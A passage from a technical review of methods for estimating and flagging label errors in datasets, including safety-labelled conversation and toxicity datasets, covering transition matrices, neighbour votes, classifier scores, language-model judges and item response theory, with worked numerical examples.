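The consensus equations multiply the probabilities of the individual labels, which is valid only if neighbours' errors are independent once their true class is known. A filter that marks every text containing a certain word as unsafe violates this assumption, because safe texts containing that word all receive the same wrong label and are likely to be neighbours.

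The converted Anthropic Red-Team dataset may also violate the assumption that label errors are independent among neighbours, because the conversion gave each exchange the label of its whole conversation. If a conversation contains several harmless exchanges about the same subject, they may be neighbours, and a "harmful" label on the conversation makes all their labels wrong.

Shared errors make labels seem better than they are. In an extreme version of the worked example, neighbours always receive the same label, right or wrong. The error rates are still 10% and 30%, but the probabilities of one, two and three "unsafe" labels are all 0.22. The equations give a = 0 and u = 1, which would mean that the labels are perfect and 22% of the items are unsafe, when 14% of the labels are actually wrong.

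This bias is opposite to the one caused by neighbours of different classes. A dataset can have both, and they may partly cancel out, so a plausible matrix is only weak evidence that the premises hold. Excluding neighbours from the same conversation would help with errors made in the conversion, but not with a bad keyword rule, which affects unrelated conversations in the same way.

### Error rates that vary between texts

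With two classes, the equations include only two probabilities of an "unsafe" label, one for safe items and one for unsafe items. But annotators may do well on plain insults and badly on medical questions or irony. If so, the estimator has to fit several error rates with two numbers.

Suppose that in the worked example annotators make no errors on half of the safe texts and mislabel 20% of the other half. The average error rate for safe texts is still 10%. If neighbours come from the same half, the probabilities of one, two and three "unsafe" labels become 0.22, 0.114 and 0.0718. Solving the equations gives the following result:

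| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share truly unsafe | 20% | 26.5% |
| Safe items mislabelled | 10% | 6.6% |
| Unsafe items mislabelled | 30% | 35.4% |

The estimate is wrong about both classes, because the badly labelled safe texts produce patterns that partly resemble those of unsafe texts.

Zhu and colleagues address this by dividing the dataset into regions and estimating a separate matrix for each. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with artificial errors that depended on the image, using 300 regions of 250 images. They then trained a classifier that corrected for the estimated errors. With 60% wrong labels, local matrices raised its accuracy on clean test images from 70.7% to 77.4%. With 20% wrong labels, the gain was only 0.3 points.

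Smaller regions also provide less data. On CIFAR-100, where each matrix has 10,000 entries, five local matrices led to lower accuracy than one global matrix (49.8% against 53.0% with 60% wrong labels). A region may contain too few items of one class to estimate that class's error rate well. Zhu and colleagues filled such gaps with values from the global matrix. This could be a common problem for safety data, since many regions of ordinary conversation would contain almost nothing harmful. Those are also the regions where a user would most like to know how often annotators miss harm.

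### Labels that are wrong more often than right

In the worked example, the label counts don't determine which solution, 0.1 or 0.7, belongs to which class. The counts also fit a dataset in which 80% of the items are truly unsafe and only 10% of those have the label "unsafe", while 70% of the safe items have it. The estimator uses the first interpretation, on the assumption that labels are usually right.

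The 2021 algorithm starts from this assumption. With two classes, it begins with a matrix that has about 88% on the diagonal, then adjusts it. If someone had accidentally swapped the two labels throughout a dataset, the estimator would probably produce a matrix showing that most labels were correct when nearly all were wrong. Reading a handful of items would be enough to catch the mistake.

Cautious annotators are a less extreme case. If they label 20% of the unsafe items "unsafe" and none of the safe ones, most unsafe items have the wrong label, and the condition in the proof fails. With two classes, the user can still recover the error pattern by assuming that unsafe items get the label "unsafe" more often than safe items do. With more classes, matching the rows to the classes can be harder.

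If safe and unsafe items receive the label "unsafe" equally often, the divisor m₂ − m₁² is zero. Every class share then fits the data equally well, under any assumption about the order of the rows.

### What the published matrices imply

The estimate for Anthropic Harmless has this form, with two identical rows. But splitting each pair into a "harmless" and a "harmful" conversation could produce such a matrix even if the labels were informative. According to the description of *Docta*, the two conversations in a pair differ in the assistant's last response. If the embedding mostly reflects the text they share, each region contains about equal numbers of both labels, and neighbouring labels look random however carefully the raters compared the pairs. The program also added the last responses as separate items, which removes the shared text but still leaves two answers to the same request.

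The labels may still be close to useless for single conversations, since GPT-2 reached only 50.3% accuracy on them, about the same as BERT. The credibility of 0.5 adds little to that evidence because the matrix can't distinguish bad labels from neighbours of different classes. The matrix also doesn't determine the share of harmful items, which the program needs to set the number of labels to flag.

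*Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* claims that cleaning made this matrix identifiable. The rows did differ more after cleaning, with error rates of 22.8% and 23.8%, but like the other rises in credibility, this could have happened even if many of the new labels were wrong.

The problem with the toxicity matrix is that it conflicts with the reported share of toxic labels. As noted earlier, it implies that at least 29.7% of the comments are labelled "toxic", while *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* reports 14%. The matrix estimated after cleaning implies at least 24.4%, but the program changed only 4.82% of all labels, so the toxic share can't have risen above 18.8%.

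All seven Civil Comments matrices seem to be affected. The lowest share of harmful labels that any of them allows is 26.5%, for severe toxicity. But the paper says the comment data has about ten harmless labels for every harmful one, a harmful share of about 9%.

Neighbours with different true labels are unlikely to explain this on their own. They distort the counts of pairs and triples, but each label's share is counted without using neighbours, so a matrix fitted to the full data should roughly reproduce it. The sample used for the estimate may therefore have had a different mix of labels, or the search may have stopped at a poor solution.

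One possible reason for a different mix is that someone balanced the two labels before the estimate, so that half the sampled comments were labelled toxic, but this is a conjecture. The 2021 algorithm draws items at random without balancing the labels, although Zhu and colleagues did balance them in training batches for Clothing1M, a collection of clothing photographs.

The conjecture is easy to test for consistency. In a balanced sample, the toxicity matrix would imply that 42.6% of the sampled comments were truly toxic. Restoring the original mix of 86% non-toxic and 14% toxic labels then gives these values for the whole dataset:

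| | Published matrix | After undoing the supposed balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments labelled toxic | 29.7% | 6.4% |
| Toxic comments labelled non-toxic | 22.7% | 64.3% |
| Data credibility | 0.736 | 0.54 |

Balancing would remove the conflict with the label count, and about 21% of all labels would then be wrong. That is far more than the 9% in the 200-item spot check, but a larger check supports it. In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, annotators also found 415 wrong labels among 1,000 flagged comments and 189 among 1,000 unflagged ones. Since the program flagged 4.82% of all comments, this implies an overall error rate of about 20%. The larger check is therefore consistent with the conjecture that someone balanced the labels, but doesn't confirm it.

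The same check is much weaker for the conversation datasets. The BeaverTails matrix is compatible with any share of "unsafe" labels between 15.4% and 88.9%, so a dataset with fairly balanced classes would pass the check even if the estimated error rates were far off.

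## Scoring and flagging single labels

The transition matrix gives a dataset's error rates, but not which labels are wrong. To find those, the framework uses the neighbouring items again to give every item a label score. Zhu, Dong and Liu (2021) developed this method on photographs in *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict*.

For each item, the program finds the nearest neighbours in the embedding. Zhu and colleagues used ten, where the matrix estimator uses two. The shares of the different labels among these neighbours form a vote. If eight neighbours have the label "unsafe" and two have the label "safe", the vote is 0.8 for "unsafe" and 0.2 for "safe". The score is the cosine similarity between this vote and a vote that is unanimous for the item's given label:

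score = share of neighbours with the given label ÷ √(sum of the squared shares of all labels).

Here the divisor is √(0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.825. The item's score is 0.2 ÷ 0.825 = 0.24 if its own label is "safe" and 0.8 ÷ 0.825 = 0.97 if its label is "unsafe". The score is 1 when all ten neighbours share the item's label and 0 when none of them do.

With three or more classes, the simple share of supporting neighbours can mislead, though it is easier to read than the cosine score. Suppose item A has the second label and its neighbours vote 0.6, 0.4 and 0 for the three classes, while item B has the first label and its neighbours vote 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. By simple share, B looks more suspicious (0.34 against 0.40), although its label is the most common one among its neighbours. The cosine score is 0.59 for B and 0.55 for A, so A looks more suspicious, which is more sensible. With two classes, the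 cosine always rises with the share, so both give the same ranking. All eleven safety datasets have two classes, so their reviewers can simply count neighbours.

Using more neighbours makes the vote less vulnerable to a few wrong labels, but the additional ones are further away and more likely to belong to another class. Zhu and colleagues derive a lower bound on the chance that a majority vote is right, and use it to compare 5 neighbours with 20 when up to 40% of labels are wrong. If all 5 neighbours share the item's class 80% of the time, 20 neighbours give a better bound only if all 20 share it more than 53% of the time.

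### Where to cut the list

The program could flag every label that most of the neighbours contradict, and Zhu and colleagues tested this as an alternative. The safety framework instead uses ranking. It makes a separate list for each given label, puts the lowest scores first, and flags as many items as the transition matrix predicts errors. In the terms of *Annotation Error Detection*, the matrix turns a scorer into a flagger. The number comes from Bayes' rule, which converts the chance of a label given the true class into the chance of a true class given the label:

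share of label j to flag = 1 − T_jj × P(true label = j) ÷ P(given label = j).

In the earlier example of 10,000 items, annotators mislabelled 10% of the 8,000 safe items and 30% of the 2,000 unsafe ones. They gave the label "unsafe" to 800 safe items and 1,400 unsafe ones, so the program flags 800 of the 2,200 "unsafe" labels, or about 36%. They gave the label "safe" to 7,200 safe items and 600 unsafe ones, so the program flags 600 of the 7,800 "safe" labels, or about 8%.

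The lists have to be separate because the score is a rank and not a probability. Suppose that every item in this example has ten neighbours of its own true class, and that errors are independent. These are the items whose given label has the support of exactly four neighbours:

| Given label | Score | Items | Wrong labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "unsafe" | 0.55 | about 60 | about 9 | 15% |
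| "safe" | 0.55 | about 121 | about 120 | 99% |

Labels with the same score are probably right in one list and almost certainly wrong in the other. This is because annotators often miss unsafe items but rarely mislabel safe ones. A truly unsafe item can therefore easily have six neighbours labelled "safe", while a truly safe item almost never has six neighbours labelled "unsafe". A reviewer who read 0.55 as a 55% chance of being right would be far off in both cases.

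Under these ideal conditions, the method would find about 1,360 of the 1,400 errors, with precision and recall both at 97%. Both figures depend on the neighbours sharing a true class, and the number of flags also depends on the matrix. If the labels were perfect but the matrix showed 10% errors, the program would still wrongly flag roughly 10% of the items.

Ties are a smaller difficulty. With ten neighbours and two classes, a score has only eleven possible values, so thousands of items in a large dataset can share a score, and the cut-off usually falls among tied items. Zhu and colleagues mention giving closer neighbours more weight in the vote, which would break most of these ties.

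### The published flag rates

Across the eleven safety datasets, the program flagged between 2.22% of labels (obscene comments) and 15.11% (Anthropic Harmless). The headline figure of 6.16% is the unweighted average of the eleven rates. Without the two Anthropic datasets, the average falls to 4.48%. Weighting each dataset by its size would give a little over 4%, because the seven Civil Comments datasets are much larger than the rest.

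*Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* acknowledges that people verified only some of these flags. In the one large check, which covered toxicity labels, annotators confirmed fewer than half of the flags.

Some flags in the published examples look right, and others are doubtful. In SafeRLHF, raters marked an answer about reducing inequality through minimum wages and taxes as "unsafe", and the program changed it to "safe". The raters' label looks like a plain error, which the neighbours exposed. In another exchange, a user asks how to find the combination to the boss's safe, and the assistant recommends asking the boss and adds that professional safecrackers exist but are costly. The raters marked this "safe", and the program changed it to "unsafe". Other exchanges about breaking into safes may well be mostly unsafe, so the neighbours' vote could reflect the topic more than the answer.

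The gap between the flag rates and the error rates that the matrices imply varies widely. For obscene comments, the number of labels the program flagged was only 8% of the minimum number of errors that the matrix allows. For Anthropic Red-Team, the closest match, it was 71%.

The authors consider the program conservative, which fits the results on the conversation datasets fairly well. In BeaverTails it flagged 6.96% of the labels, so even if every flag were right, it would have found only about two thirds of the errors that the 200-item check implies. But the Bayes cut-off itself isn't conservative, so some other part of the method must explain why the program flags too few labels.

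The balanced sample, suggested earlier as an explanation for the toxicity matrix, doesn't explain the discrepancy here. After correcting for the balancing, the label error rate is still about 21%, more than four times the 4.82% of labels that the program flagged.

A more promising candidate is the way the original method combines repeated runs. Zhu and colleagues ran the detector 21 times on randomly altered copies of the images and flagged an item only if more than half of the runs did. This can remove many flags if the runs flag different items. Suppose each run flags 1,000 labels at random from 2,500 borderline cases. Each case then has a 40% chance of being flagged in any one run but only a 17% chance of being flagged in a majority, so the final list contains about 440 labels. If each run drew its 1,000 flags from 5,000 borderline cases, the list would contain about five.

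Whether this explains the published rates depends on how the software treats text. Cropping or mirroring a photograph changes its embedding a little, but comments have no obvious equivalent, so the runs would have to differ in some other way, such as through random sampling. The published rates may instead count only the labels the program changed, after it dropped low-scoring labels that most neighbours still supported. Either explanation would make the flag rate unsuitable for estimating the error rate.

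The rates also depend heavily on how the user sets up the task. The description of the *Docta* software reports 3,165 errors among 38,961 red-team conversations, or 8%, using the original five-level ratings. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* reports 12.36%, using two classes and adding single exchanges. For the pairs of conversations in Anthropic Harmless, the software's description reports 11,959 errors among 42,537 pairs, or 28%, while the paper reports 5.4%. The description lists only 484 of its errors as reversed pairs, so most of the "errors" seem to be something other than a rater choosing the wrong conversation.

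### Scores from a trained classifier

Most other label scores come from a classifier trained on the given labels. A classifier can learn which words separate a harmful reply from a harmless one, a distinction that a general-purpose embedding may not capture. But it can also learn the label errors. To limit this, developers often use cross-validation. They divide the dataset into, say, five parts, train on four and predict the labels of the fifth, and repeat until every item has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it.

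The simplest score is *self-confidence*, the probability the classifier assigns to the item's given label. The *margin* is that probability minus the highest probability of any other label. Kuan and Mueller collected scores of this kind in a 2022 workshop paper, *Model-agnostic label quality scoring to detect real-world label errors*. These scores work with any classifier that produces probabilities, but they only rank the labels, so a user still has to decide how many to check.

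A classifier's loss on an item, which is minimized in training, is usually the negative logarithm of self-confidence, so ranking by loss is the same as ranking by self-confidence. A label with a probability of 0.95 has a loss of 0.05, and one with a probability of 0.10 has a loss of 2.30. Chong, Hong and Manning proposed in 2022 to use the loss under a pretrained language model, and *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* cites them for the claim that such models are inherently capable of finding label errors in text. Their method differs from ordinary loss ranking because the model brings knowledge of language from outside the dataset. The user needs to be able to run the model and, usually, to train it further on the task.

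*Confident learning*, by Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, adds an estimate of how many labels are wrong. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, set out its steps. The method first calculates a threshold for each class, which is the average probability of that class among the items labelled with it. If an item's probability for some class exceeds that class's threshold, the item counts as a confident member of the class. Here is an invented example with eight texts:

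| Text | Given label | Probability of "unsafe" | Self-confidence | Confident class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | unsafe | 0.95 | 0.95 | unsafe |
| B | unsafe | 0.85 | 0.85 | unsafe |
| C | unsafe | 0.50 | 0.50 | none |
| D | unsafe | 0.10 | 0.10 | safe |
| E | safe | 0.05 | 0.95 | safe |
| F | safe | 0.10 | 0.90 | safe |
| G | safe | 0.55 | 0.45 | none |
| H | safe | 0.70 | 0.30 | unsafe |

The threshold for "unsafe" is the average of 0.95, 0.85, 0.50 and 0.10, which is 0.60. The threshold for "safe" is the average self-confidence of texts E to H, which is 0.65. Texts D and H meet the threshold for the class opposite to their given label, so the method counts them as likely errors. The classifier gives text G a 0.55 probability of being "unsafe", which is below the threshold, so the method does not count it as a likely error despite its "safe" label. A rule that flagged every disagreement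 between classifier and label would have flagged G as well.

Among the texts that have a confident class, one in three of those labelled "unsafe" is a likely error, as is one in three of those labelled "safe". Each group has four texts, so the estimate is 1.33 errors per group. One version of the method rounds this to one and flags the text with the lowest self-confidence in each group, which gives D and H again. This closely resembles the Bayes cut-off, but uses a classifier's probabilities instead of the neighbours' votes.

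Separate thresholds for each label are useful when harmful texts are rare. A classifier that has seen few harmful texts may give them low probabilities of being "unsafe" even when it ranks them correctly. If the texts labelled "unsafe" have an average probability of 0.40 for that label, the threshold is 0.40, and a text with a probability of 0.45 counts as a confident "unsafe".

Methods based on *training dynamics* also use a classifier's predictions, but record them throughout training. Classifiers tend to learn the general pattern before they memorise individual exceptions. Suppose that over four passes through the data, the probability the classifier assigns to a wrong label goes from 0.10 to 0.20, 0.60 and 0.95, while the probability it assigns to a correct label goes from 0.80 to 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98. After the last pass the two probabilities are almost equal, but their averages over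 the four passes are 0.46 and 0.91. These methods need only one training run, with the predictions saved from each pass.

Many of these choices make no difference when there are only two classes. The margin is twice the self-confidence minus 1, so the two scores always rank the items in the same order. Pickler and colleagues confirmed this on a two-class dataset of credit-card transactions, where margin and loss at the end of training both missed 13.57% of the errors. Evidence that one score works better on ten or a hundred classes therefore has little bearing on a dataset labelled "safe" and "unsafe".

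### Tests on planted and real errors

To test a detector, researchers need to know which labels are wrong. They can do this easily by changing some labels at random in clean data. Collecting labels from people and comparing them with a trusted set is harder, but the errors are closer to those a user faces.

Zhu and colleagues did both with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They measured the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number and is high only if both are high. The neighbour method used an embedding trained on the same photographs without any labels, while the other methods trained a network on the wrong labels along with the right ones. The researchers then repeated the tests with one embedding for all methods, from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and captions. The table gives the F1 scores for human errors:

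| Method | CIFAR-10, separate networks | CIFAR-10, shared embedding | CIFAR-100, separate networks | CIFAR-100, shared embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour ranking | 83.3% | 87.5% | 74.7% | 79.2% |
| Confident learning | 55.9% | 69.8% | 64.6% | 67.6% |
| CORES | 65.0% | 83.2% | 3.5% | 38.5% |
| TracIn | 55.0% | 81.9% | 61.8% | 79.3% |

(CORES sieves out suspicious items by their loss during training, and TracIn measures how strongly training on an item affects the model's own prediction for it.)

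With separate networks, the neighbour method leads by 18 points on CIFAR-10 and by 10 on CIFAR-100. With a shared embedding, its lead over the best alternative falls to about 4 points on CIFAR-10 and disappears on CIFAR-100. Much of the larger lead with separate networks therefore seems to have come from the embedding. Confident learning stays well behind in both comparisons.

The method also tolerated fairly poor embeddings. With a small network trained on ImageNet, only 36% of the CIFAR-10 images had neighbours that all shared their true class, yet the F1 score for human errors was 75.4%. One or two neighbours of the wrong class often don't change the order of the scores much. But with an embedding learned from CIFAR-100 images, the share fell to 19% and the F1 score to 60%. *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026), which applied the method to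 labelled objects within images, also found it sensitive to the choice of embedding and distance measure. Ranking consistently beat majority voting in that paper, and it won six of eight comparisons in the tests by Zhu and colleagues that used separate networks.

Comparing these scores with those for planted errors doesn't reliably show how much harder human errors are to find, because high F1 scores are easier to achieve when errors are common. When Zhu and colleagues changed 60% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random, the neighbour method scored 95.6%, against 83.3% for human errors, but only about 16% of the human labels were wrong. Flagging every label would score 75% with 60% errors and 28% with 16%.

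Pickler and colleagues used a measure that is easier to interpret. They let each method flag exactly as many items as there were errors and counted the share of errors it missed. At that point precision equals recall, so a method that misses 20% of the errors also has 20% false flags. They compared 25 variants of classifier-based scores in 17 settings. The most consistent performer was a new combination that averages the predicted probabilities over all of training and then takes the margin. The table compares it with the version of confident learning described above, using cross-validation:

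| Dataset | Kind of error | Error rate | Missed by averaged margin | Missed by confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | random | 20% | 7.2% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | random | 50% | 5.7% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | human | 9.0% | 23.4% | 37.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | human | 40.2% | 12.6% | 16.5% |
| Clothing1M | real | 38.3% | 28.4% | 38.4% |
| Food-101N | real | 18.5% | 35.1% | 44.7% |

The CIFAR-10 rows use the same photographs and the same type of network, so they are reasonably comparable. With 40% human errors, the averaged margin missed about twice as many errors as it did with 20% or 50% random errors. The human labels with 9% errors are probably the most relevant to a carefully annotated safety dataset, and the margin missed nearly a quarter of those errors. Part of that difference may come from the lower error rate, since rare errors are harder to pick out.

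Confident learning is designed to determine how many labels to flag, so fixing that number could put it at a disadvantage. Pickler and colleagues therefore also ran a comparison in which confident learning determined the number and the averaged margin flagged the same number of labels. On the labels with 9% human errors, the averaged margin still missed fewer errors (30.6%) than confident learning (37.9%). Confident learning depends heavily on cross-validation, without which it missed 76.5% of these errors, presumably because the network had memorised many of the wrong labels. Cross-validation generally made the averages over training slightly worse.

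Real errors are harder to find than random ones because annotators tend to mislabel examples that resemble the wrong class. If an obvious death threat is randomly relabelled "safe", its neighbours' labels will differ. A human annotator is more likely to miss a politely worded threat. If its ten nearest neighbours are harmless polite messages labelled "safe", the wrong label matches all of them and gets a perfect score of 1. A classifier trained on many such mistakes will also tend to repeat them.

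Results from other tasks are similar. The audit of scanned documents described earlier found that automated methods caught fewer than a quarter of the wrong labels. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) tested three detectors and two simple baselines on errors that reviewers had confirmed in existing datasets, such as missing or misplaced boxes around objects. All five performed poorly, although earlier work with planted errors had reported much better results.

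These tests leave some doubt about how well any of the methods would work on safety data. Zhu and colleagues used only images. Pickler and colleagues used images and tables of measurements, and left out neighbour methods because those rely on models trained on outside data. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) uses data closer to this, with 19 datasets of tables and text. Its labels come from simple rules, and the errors are concentrated where the rules conflict or don't apply. The keyword filter described earlier would make errors of this kind. But the test used a validation set with no label errors, which the owner of a safety dataset with doubtful labels would first have to create by hand.

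## Scores from language-model judges and from many models' answers

The label scores described so far depend on an embedding or on a classifier trained on the dataset's own labels. Alternatively, a language model, called a *judge* in this role, can read an item and the labelling rule and choose a label. If its label differs from the given one, the item is worth rechecking. The judge was trained on other data, so it may correctly label a politely worded threat even if every similar text in the dataset is labelled "safe".

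### Agreement and confidence

A single judge makes mistakes, and its answer can change with the wording of the prompt. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) therefore describes an ensemble that gives each item to several language models with varied prompts. The ensemble also uses each model's confidence, which is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next symbols before it writes its answer. Suppose a model gives 0.72 to "1" (unsafe) and 0.08 to "0" (safe). Rescaling the two numbers to add up to 1 gives a probability of 0.90 for "unsafe".

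Here are two invented texts, both labelled "safe", with the probability of "unsafe" from two models and two prompts:

| | Model 1, prompt 1 | Model 1, prompt 2 | Model 2, prompt 1 | Model 2, prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Text B | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

Going by the average, the ensemble would call both texts unsafe, but with a confidence threshold of 0.8, it would flag only text A. For ratings from 1 to 5, the method considers only differences of more than one point. In the experiments of *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, a label was more likely to be wrong the more confidently the ensemble contradicted it, so it makes sense to review the most confident disagreements first.

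Even an accurate judge can produce mostly false flags if the dataset has few errors. Suppose a judge chooses the right one of two labels for 95% of items, whether or not the given label is right. In a dataset of 10,000 items, its disagreements would look like this:

| Share of labels that are wrong | Label errors flagged | Correct labels flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 48 | 498 | 9% |
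| 6% | 570 | 470 | 55% |
| 37% | 3,515 | 315 | 92% |

The first row gives the error rate that human auditors found in ATBench's safe-or-unsafe verdicts. A judge that is wrong ten times as often as the labels is useful there mainly for shortening the list a person has to read.

In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) compared human safety labels with those from 37 chat models, each tested with five kinds of prompt. Their eight datasets contain 534 entries and cover topics such as harmful behaviour, illegal activity and attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards. They report high agreement for GPT-4o, several open models with at least 32 billion parameters and a few smaller ones. The best prompt depended on the model. One person supplied all the human labels. The datasets also had similar numbers of harmful and harmless entries,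 so the results are weak evidence of precision on a dataset where harm or label errors are rare.

Biskupski and Kleber also had to drop three OpenAI models because content filters blocked inputs that looked illegal or harmful. This is a problem for checking safety data, since a judge may refuse the items that most need checking. A refusal should count as a missing answer, never as agreement with the given label.

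Judges are also less dependable when the label is a matter of interpretation. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, note that models often match paid annotators on fairly objective tasks but are less consistent on subjective ones. They estimate how much of a model's error comes from the task by giving the same instructions to people who had no part in setting the reference labels. If the people err on a share h of the items and the model on a share m, the method attributes m × h ÷ (h + m) to the task. With h = 20% and m = 30%, that is 12 percentage points, which leaves 18 for the model. The formula is more a convention than a measurement, since it would still attribute half of the model's errors to the model if both erred on the same 20% of items. The human comparison is still useful, because a judge's disagreement with the given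 labels doesn't show that they are wrong if careful people disagree with them about as often.

### Directing a reviewer with one judge

In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) used a judge to decide what a human reviewer should read first. FOLIO and MALLS are datasets of English sentences, each labelled with a translation into first-order logic, a formal language for statements such as "every child has a mother". One MALLS sentence states that a vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities, but its label reverses the condition and means that relaxing vacations include those things.

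Two reviewers with training in logic checked 275 FOLIO entries and 100 MALLS entries. Each reviewed half and then cross-checked the other half. They found wrong formulas in 117 FOLIO entries (42.5%) and 42 MALLS entries (42%). Before discussion, they disagreed about the correctness of 9.1% of the FOLIO entries and 7% of the MALLS entries, far too few to explain these error rates. They also judged 17.8% of the FOLIO entries and 51% of the MALLS entries ambiguous.

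The FOLIO error rate depends on what counts as an entry. Of the 275 entries, 73 are stories of about six sentences, and a story counts as wrong if any of its sentences is wrong. If each of the 117 wrong entries contained only one wrong sentence, 18% of the approximately 640 sentences would be wrong.

In the method that worked best, the judge receives the sentence, the recorded formula and the meanings of its symbols. It outputs "yes" (correct), "no" (incorrect) or "?" (ambiguous or uncertain), with a replacement formula unless the output is "yes". The reviewer then reads the entries with malformed outputs first, followed by those marked "?", "no" and "yes". Brunello and colleagues simulated a perfect reviewer who corrects every error they read. With Google's Gemma 4 31B as the judge, this reviewer had to read about 20% of the entries in FOLIO and about 5% in MALLS to bring each dataset to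 90% accuracy. Reading the original entries in random order would have required reading 76% of either dataset.

Some of this gain must come from the judge's own replacement formulas rather than from better ordering. MALLS started at 58% accuracy, so a reviewer working alone would have to correct at least 32% of the entries to reach 90%, even with a list that put every error first. Reviewing 5% of the entries can add at most five points, so the replacements must have brought MALLS to about 85%, and FOLIO to at least 70%, before the simulated review began. The method is useful if the replacements are good, but it relies on automatic correction as much as on directed review.

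The judge answered "yes" for about half of the entries, and more than 97% of those were correct, so it was a good guide to what the reviewer could skip. It marked only about 3% of the correct FOLIO formulas as wrong. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker judge, helped much less. Even with the best prompts, the reviewer had to read at least 46% of FOLIO and 37% of MALLS. Prompts that told Gemma to assume there was an error until it had looked and found none did worse than neutral prompts.

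Brunello and colleagues ran the same method on 213 student formulas that an automatic tool had already verified, and the judges' changes lowered accuracy by at most five points. They advise testing a judge on a small calibration set before using it on new data, because the method relies on judges rarely rejecting correct labels.

### Four models and 44 rules

*SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) combines several models to check benchmarks for turning English questions into database queries. Each question's label is a reference query. Two queries can be written differently and both be right, so the method runs both and compares the results. In one faulty item, the answer should list the account numbers of all clients who meet certain conditions, but the reference query returns only the first.

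SALUS works in four steps:

1. GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write a query for every question.
2. A set of 44 rules compares these queries and their results with the reference query. Each rule votes "correct" or "incorrect" or abstains. One group of rules compares the results, another the structure of the queries, and a third checks the wording of the question (for example, "how many" should lead to a count).
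3. A statistical model estimates how reliable each rule is from the way the rules agree with one another, much as the transition-matrix estimator uses agreement between neighbours. It then picks the 250 reference queries that seem most clearly right and the 250 that seem most clearly wrong.
4. Using those 500 items, the program learns for which kinds of query each language model is trustworthy, and weights the four verdicts accordingly.

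SALUS is trained without human labels. To test it, two PhD students independently checked 298 items from the BIRD benchmark. They agreed on 86% of the items, and two professors settled the rest. In total, 166 items had errors. On this set, SALUS has an F1 score of 91.9%, with 91.1% precision and 92.8% recall.

A random sample of 200 BIRD items gives a better idea of performance in practice. It contains 68 errors and 132 correct items, and the larger set adds 98 known errors but no correct items. SALUS wrongly flags the same 15 correct items in both, so its precision is 91.1% on the larger set and 80.5% on the random sample. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall on the random sample.

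| Method | Errors found (of 68) | Correct items flagged (of 132) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 51 | 15 | 76.1% |
| Majority vote of the four models | 60 | 25 | 78.4% |
| SALUS | 62 | 15 | 85.5% |
| SALUS, not trained on the tested items | 60 | 18 | 82.2% |

The rules and weights found two more errors than a plain majority vote and raised ten fewer false flags. A simple vote therefore achieves most of the recall, and adding the rules and weights mainly saves the reviewer time. Zhou and colleagues estimate that running the four models on all 1,534 items cost about $51.

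They used hand-checked samples to correct for missed errors and false flags. They estimate that 37% of the reference queries in BIRD's November 2025 release are wrong (95% confidence interval: 30 to 43%), as are 27% of those in another benchmark, Spider (21 to 33%). BIRD's team had reviewed the data for that release, but 47 of the 68 errors in the random sample remained.

It isn't clear how well this would work on a safety dataset, because a program can't check a toxicity label the way it checks a query, by running it and comparing the results. Precision would also be lower where errors are rarer. At the rates measured on BIRD, about two thirds of the flags would be false in a dataset where 6% of the labels are wrong.

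### Item response theory

The methods above count how many models reject a label, but which models reject it also matters. When only weak models disagree with the label, the item is probably just hard. The label itself looks doubtful when strong models disagree with it and weak ones match it.

*Item response theory* makes this idea precise. Psychologists developed it for exams, where a pupil's score depends both on the pupil and on the questions. The theory gives every pupil an ability, θ, and describes every question by a curve that shows how the chance of a correct answer changes with ability. The version with four parameters is

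P(correct) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)).

Here σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty b is the ability at which the curve is halfway between its floor and ceiling, and the discrimination a sets how steep the curve is. The floor c is a very weak pupil's chance of answering correctly, which guessing can raise above 0, and the ceiling d is a very strong pupil's chance, which careless mistakes can keep below 1. For a question with four options, a floor of 0.25, a ceiling of 1 and a difficulty of 0, a pupil of ability 0 has a 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625 chance of answering correctly.

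In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) treat language models as the pupils and benchmark items as the exam questions. A model's answer counts as correct if it matches the given label. An item with a low ceiling is suspicious because even a very strong model would rarely match its label.

They first estimate the models' abilities from the items on which better models generally do better, to reduce the effect of bad labels on those estimates. They then hold the abilities fixed and fit a curve to each item. The fitted ceiling isn't a very good score, because it was above 0.999 for 12,357 of the 19,164 fitted items, which leaves those items almost tied. The fitting procedure can also settle on a poor solution. For one mislabelled item it returned a ceiling of 0.73, which looks only mildly suspicious.

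Land and Bikel therefore fit each item twice more, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0. Because the discrimination is always positive, the first curve must rise with ability or stay nearly flat, and the second must fall or stay nearly flat. If the falling curve fits better, stronger models reject the given label more often, and the method flags the item.

In this invented example, each item has two options, and the table gives the share of models at each of five levels of ability whose answer matches the given label.

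| Ability | −1.5 | −0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard item, correct label | 51% | 52% | 59% | 75% | 91% |
| Mislabelled item | 57% | 49% | 30% | 11% | 3% |

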